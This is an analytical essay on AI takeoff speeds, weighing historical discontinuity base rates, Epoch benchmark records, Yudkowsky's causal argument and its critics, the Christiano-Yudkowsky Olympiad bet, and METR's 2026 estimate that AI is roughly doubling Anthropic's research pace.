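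The investigation included two cases from AI, and neither jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend. One was AlexNet, a neural network that did much better than its rivals in a 2012 contest to label images. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with, which is very little evidence for projecting ten more years of ordinary progress. The other case, chess programs, has a better record, because ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point about four years ahead of the trend stands out.

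Some kinds of metric also jump more often than others. AI Impacts distinguished the *features* of a technology, which are desirable but not its main purpose, from its *performance*, which is roughly what people want it for. This table includes large jumps that were not robust:

| Kind of metric | Example | Trends | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Size of the largest ships | 16 | 11 |
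| Technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 0 |
| All others | Total production of books | 8 | 1 |

The pattern fits an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a fairly gradual takeoff. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano argues that features nobody is trying to improve can change very quickly, but that AI's usefulness should grow more steadily because companies will be trying to improve it. However, six performance trends are a small sample, and the count of zero depends on leaving out two apparent jumps of more than a thousand years each in cotton ginning, which may only reflect missing records of early gins.

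### Smooth metrics found afterwards

One reader of Sempere's count thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous change was almost useless, because anyone who searches long enough can find a metric on which an event looks continuous. The reader argued that even the coronavirus pandemic was continuous by that standard, since the number of cases followed a smooth line. The reader thought it more useful to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. Large ships, for example, may have improved gradually for the Europeans who built them, but their arrival was abrupt for the Aztecs.

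Alexander illustrates the same problem with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal about a slight improvement on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of zero in both years, because the AI makes one year's progress in each. People in the example can measure the AI's IQ only vaguely until much later, so they would not have had the smooth curve in time to use it.

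People had this argument about GPT-3 as well. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Alexander's post, pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Gwern, a writer on AI, answered that nobody could have known beforehand how low perplexity had to fall for a model to become useful. Yudkowsky called the appeal to such trends a "shell game", in which people point to a smooth curve and then expect the abilities that matter to improve smoothly too. Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast gradual change in jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and that Yudkowsky could propose another measure.

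Christiano's offer addresses the complaint about hindsight, because both sides would choose the metric before they knew the result. It is less useful for forecasting the abilities that worry Yudkowsky most. There is no record of AI systems gradually getting better at inventing superweapons, so Christiano has no trend to extrapolate.

Sempere instead replied that he had not been explaining jumps away. He counted radar as a discontinuity even though engineers improved it through several versions during the Second World War, because they did so quickly and German submarines became much less effective. He added that even if he had wrongly classed some jumps as gradual, the 12 big jumps he found would still give a lower bound of 24%. This is a good reply to the objection that he found too few jumps, but he also admitted that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many, in which case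 24% could be too high.

The objection is weaker against AI Impacts, because it chose metrics in the hope of finding jumps and did not generally look for better-fitting curves. The warship example shows what can happen when someone looks for a better-fitting curve.

Another commenter on Sempere's post argued the opposite, that jumps are easier to get than people suppose because a jump in any strategically important ability would count, not only a jump in one particular metric. For example, GPT-3 might have followed the trend in perplexity and still have been a jump in reasoning or writing code, although the commenter doubted that it was.

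If this is right, the base rate for one trend is too low for AI as a whole. Suppose ten important abilities each have an 8% chance of a large robust discontinuity. If they are independent, the chance of at least one jump is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. Abilities in the same AI system tend to improve together, which would lower the figure towards 8%. A forecaster who counts a jump in any ability also needs to list the abilities beforehand, because with enough metrics they could find a jump afterwards as easily as a smooth curve.

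### A new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on November 9, 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting models and found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

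At 14 points a year, the five extra points equal about four months of progress. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on September 3, a little over two months before Fable 5.2. AI Impacts' formula subtracts that elapsed time, so the jump was about two months.

A jump of ten years, the smallest that AI Impacts reports, would require a score about 140 points above the trend. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, 48 points below Fable 5.2. If a company gained another 48 points in two months, the formula would give a jump of only about three years. AI Impacts would not report that jump, although it would leave governments and safety researchers almost no time to respond.

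Measuring a jump in years compares it with the existing rate of progress, so the same threshold is much harder to reach on a fast trend. A commenter on Sempere's post calculated that if a secret AI project had spent a trillion dollars when the largest known ones cost about 100 million, the 10,000-fold increase would have counted as slightly less than four years, because the computing power used in AI was growing so quickly. By contrast, almost nobody built anything taller than the Great Pyramid for thousands of years, so the Eiffel Tower could be 10,000 years ahead of the trend.

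The measure can also miss a change in speed. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6, up from the previous best of 130.0 in June. At the 6 points a year typical of models without reasoning, that is a jump of less than a year, but the best scores then began rising more than twice as fast. Epoch AI tested for an acceleration with four metrics, including a mathematics index and the length of tasks that models can complete, and found one in the Capabilities Index and some of the others. Land speed records sped up even more sharply, from gains of 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it treated all the records as one linear trend.

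Even the size of Fable 5.2's two-month jump is uncertain. Epoch's trend predicted a score of about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1, so the new record was unusually high but still within the range. Bogaart and colleagues called it "just one data point". GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in an earlier analysis by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and later changed to 169. That change equals more than two and a half months of progress, which is longer than Fable 5.2's jump.

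GPT-6 Astra also holds the record on only some metrics. Lee gave it 170 in mathematics, the highest score so far, but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. On Artificial Analysis's general index, it tied with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and scored five points below Fable 5.1. Someone using the software engineering score or the general index would have to compare Fable 5.2 with a model other than Astra.

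By mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch's index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A later model that meets it could be a big change for employers even if it scores only a few points higher on the index.

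## When facts about AI should override the historical record

People made all the progress in these records, with brains that hardly changed over the period. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that forecasters should therefore not extend old trends past the point where AI systems take over the research.

### Yudkowsky's argument from causes

His main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. His first premise is that the doubling time depends on how fast engineers can acquire the knowledge and tools for each new generation of chips, which requires more knowledge and better tools than the last. His second premise is that these engineers have always thought at about the same speed, whereas AIs doing this research could think faster and use better chips to speed up further. If both premises are true, the conditions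 behind the old doubling time will no longer hold, so forecasters will have little reason to expect it to continue.

Yudkowsky compares this to an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. US data had shown that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. It seemed to follow that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But the data came from a time when the bank was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped, employers and workers began to expect and plan for higher inflation, and the curve shifted. More data from the earlier period would not have helped predict this. The argument, now called the *Lucas critique*, is that forecasters should predict the effect of a new policy by modelling the causes of people's behaviour, because a pattern observed under the old policy may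 not survive the change.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point by supposing that computing speed doubles every 18 months while researchers think at a constant speed, and that the researchers then start running on the computers they design. The next doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months and the third 4.5. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … comes to 36 months, when computing speed would become infinite. He calls this calculation "fully-as-naive" as extending the old curve, and concludes only that chips should improve faster than before.

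The infinity depends on assuming that only thinking takes time. Suppose instead that building factories takes 6 of the 18 months and never gets faster. Successive doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, approaching 6. Progress becomes up to three times as fast, which supports Yudkowsky's conclusion but is much less dramatic.

Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart continued Moore's law at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that the work might get harder as fast as the researchers got better at it. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the last, the two effects would cancel out and chips would keep doubling every 18 months. Yudkowsky answers that, in that case, human engineers should have slowed down long ago, because their thinking did not speed up.

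### Objections from Thorstad and Hanson

Engineers did not slow down, partly because companies hired more of them. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites an estimate that doubling the density of chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He argues that people who expect self-improving AI to become vastly more intelligent than humans assume very rapid growth for a long time without giving enough evidence for it. Good ideas may become harder to find, and one slow step can hold up all the others. Exponential increases in computing power have also often brought only linear gains in performance.

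An 18-fold increase over roughly 20 doublings means each doubling took about 16% more work than the one before. If the same is true in Yudkowsky's illustration, the 36 months become about 43. On these numbers, a fixed delay such as building factories matters much more than the growing difficulty of the research. But the numbers come from chips, and ideas for improving AI may run out faster.

Yudkowsky had considered some of the same evidence. He noted that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in its rating, but that better algorithms had also helped. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue with about a fifth of the computing power. He concluded that there is no single law of returns on thinking, and that forecasters need a causal model that fits all such cases.

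Hanson had objected to this kind of model during their 2008 debate. He wrote that it is "easy, way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and abstractions, so people should insist that new ones "first show their value nearby", on subjects we already know a lot about. The difficulty of designing a chip, unlike its number of transistors, has no direct measure. Hanson preferred to forecast an economy of software copies of human brains, because there is plenty of data on how people work. Yudkowsky thought this would make Hanson's growth estimates too low, because it left out faster, larger and better-designed minds. Hanson replied that one can leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible.

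Hanson's demand is a good reason to distrust precise numbers from such a model. Yudkowsky largely accepts this, saying that his own model gave only vague qualitative predictions. The demand is a weaker objection to the claim that progress would speed up at all. A mind running a million times as fast as a person's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it is hard to believe that a team of such minds would still need 18 months to design the next chip. The effect of minds ten times as fast is harder to judge, and in 2013 there were no AIs doing research to observe.

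### How far to move from a base rate

In September 2021, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues discussed in a group chat how much the history of other technologies should count once people know something about AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, supposed for the sake of argument that the impact of one technology in 20 had jumped suddenly. He would then start with a 5% chance of such a jump for AI and look for facts about AI that should change that number.

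Shah compared this to the claim that Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing about Alice should give this a probability below 10%, because few people have one. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise the probability a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot. Shah thought forecasters were still at the beginning of this process with AI, because he saw no fact about AI that should move him far from 5%.

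A probability of 5% equals odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is four times as likely if a jump is coming as if one isn't raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. To reach 50%, the evidence has to be 19 times as likely. Shah gave no rule for deciding how strong a given fact about AI is, so his method still involves some of the intuitive weighting that Kokotajlo complained about.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought the 5% should carry almost no weight. He argued that people who know they are building something like a human mind should stop asking how often inventions in general have taken over the world, just as someone who walks into a bookstore does not worry that most stores sell no books. Human intelligence has already done so, and it lets people do particle physics even though nothing in their evolutionary past required it.

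In his other example, a visitor from space tells people in 1800 that new physics will let them build a bomb able to destroy a city, and they wonder whether the first one might destroy the whole Earth. Bensinger said that they would learn next to nothing from the history of boat and building sizes, and that even rough reasoning about the physics would be more useful. Shah would still have started from 5%, but he agreed that "totally new physics" was a reason to move away from it and made reference classes harder to use.

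The bookstore example takes for granted that the customer can see what kind of shop it is, but Shah doubted that AI was about to become a different kind of thing from existing neural networks. Knowing that the shop is a bookstore also doesn't tell the customer whether it has a particular book. The record of other bookstores would help with that, but humans are the only example of a species with general intelligence taking over the world.

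Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised a practical difficulty for Bensinger. Many start-ups have a plausible story about how some fact of physics will let them revolutionize an industry. Karnofsky did not see how he could give a sudden jump in AI more than a 5% chance on such grounds without doing the same for all of these start-ups. As an example, he named the investor Peter Thiel, whose physical technology companies had, as far as Karnofsky knew, never come close to their most ambitious goals. Bensinger's approach needs some way to distinguish AI from these cases, and Karnofsky could only say that general intelligence is "different".

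Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was sympathetic to Bensinger but listed three things that people can still learn from history:

- whether different fields have deep similarities, such as shared laws of statistics
- how often people make great leaps of insight
- which mistakes people tend to make when they forecast new technology

Ngo found the first the least convincing. On the second, he argued that if great leaps are rare, people are more likely to reach human-level AI by a route that does not need one. On the third, he suggested that people usually exaggerate how different a new technology is from the old ones. Bensinger answered that neither fact would help anyone in 1800 to estimate the power of a nuclear bomb. That is true, but Ngo's reply to the second concerns how people will reach advanced AI, which affects whether it arrives suddenly.

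Christiano thought the closest reference class was AI itself. He expected progress in a field to resemble past progress in that field, and he did not see why Yudkowsky grouped future AI with natural selection and humans but left out current AI and chimpanzees.

Forecasters who rely on AI's own record still have to interpret it. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from much less play than its predecessors. Yudkowsky thought that a gain this large, if real, contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that the gain was about fourfold, after gains of perhaps fourfold and twofold in the two previous years, and noted that few people had been working on the problem. He agreed that his view depended on transformative AI coming from a much more crowded field.

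The main disagreement in both discussions was whether general intelligence differs in kind from what current AI systems have. Nate Soares, who also worked with Yudkowsky, compared the two positions using the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. In his comparison, Christiano thought AI had already had its equivalent in AlexNet, the 2012 image-labelling program, and people were now slowly making the technology useful. Yudkowsky thought some large insights were still missing, and progress could be very fast once someone found them. The record of AI since 2012 was a good guide to what would come next if Christiano was right, but on Yudkowsky's view it covered a different kind of system.

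Sempere commented that 5% was too low as a starting estimate, because he had found big discontinuities in 24% of the 50 technologies he examined. Shah accepted 24% as reasonable for a jump at some point in a technology's history, but he was asking about a jump around the time when AI reaches human level. If that stage makes up a fifth of the history and jumps are equally likely throughout, 24% becomes about 5%. Shah went lower still, because many people had worked on AI for decades, nobody could point to a likely cause of a jump, and the jump in question was far larger than most of Sempere's. He then raised his estimate to allow for the chance that he was wrong. By this stage much of his forecast depended on facts about AI, although he and Bensinger still disagreed about which facts mattered.

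### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their views would give different forecasts before AI became transformative. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the best school students. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

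In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). A commenter on Christiano's post later reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

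Both forecasters had thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Christiano called this "1 bit of epistemic credit". If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Even 2 to 1 is generous, because neither had studied the question for long. Christiano eventually thought it reasonable not to change one's trust in them much.

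Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal could raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He added that he would raise it less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems, and OpenAI's model failed to solve the sixth and hardest one. He also said the bet would be little evidence about extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate, or about steady progress in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine.

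How OpenAI achieved the result is more relevant to the disagreement about general intelligence. Its model descended from systems like GPT-3, and Wei said the company had not relied on a narrow, task-specific method. This fits Christiano's and Shah's expectation that existing methods would keep improving, although Christiano had thought such a result very unlikely by 2025.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

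Yudkowsky's argument is easier to test now that AI companies use AI in their own research. The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for over eleven weeks to interview employees and study internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

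Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) shows how the measured speed changes with the method. The last column gives the speed of progress with AI's contribution alone, assuming AI accounts for 80% of the increase in each case.

| What METR used | Speed relative to before | With AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 times |
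| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 1.1 to 2.5 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

The 80% figure is the least certain part. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the change came from AI rather than from extra computing power or staff. Fable 5.2's record on Epoch AI's public index does not settle the question, because it was still within the expected range.

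Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, Cotra's simple model assumes that the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the researchers' speed. The researchers must therefore be working four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

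If Cotra is right, this supports both Yudkowsky and his critics. Faster research has pushed progress above the old trend, as Yudkowsky predicted, but researchers working ten times as fast have only doubled the pace of progress. But the tenfold figure comes from her model, and the staff may be overestimating how much AI helps them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That counts against Thorstad's objection for now, although a bottleneck could still appear at higher speeds.

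The finding is less relevant to Shah's 5%, which was for a sudden jump. A year at double speed puts a company only one year ahead of its old trend. But if the acceleration continues, takeoff could be fast without any single large jump.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's report. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies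 or governments deliberately slowed development.

This forecast is based partly on extending recent trends. One method gives the second half of 2027, while another, based on how much faster employees say they work, gives mid-2028. The causal model was also rerun, keeping only simulations that matched an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times in November. Their median was February 2027, but it moved later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

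Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model had performed badly. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November at less than 4%. They tried to find out why but reached no firm conclusion. If METR's estimate is right, a detailed causal model of AI progress greatly underestimated its pace over a single quarter. The group still uses that model to forecast the next year, but includes only the simulations that match the estimate.
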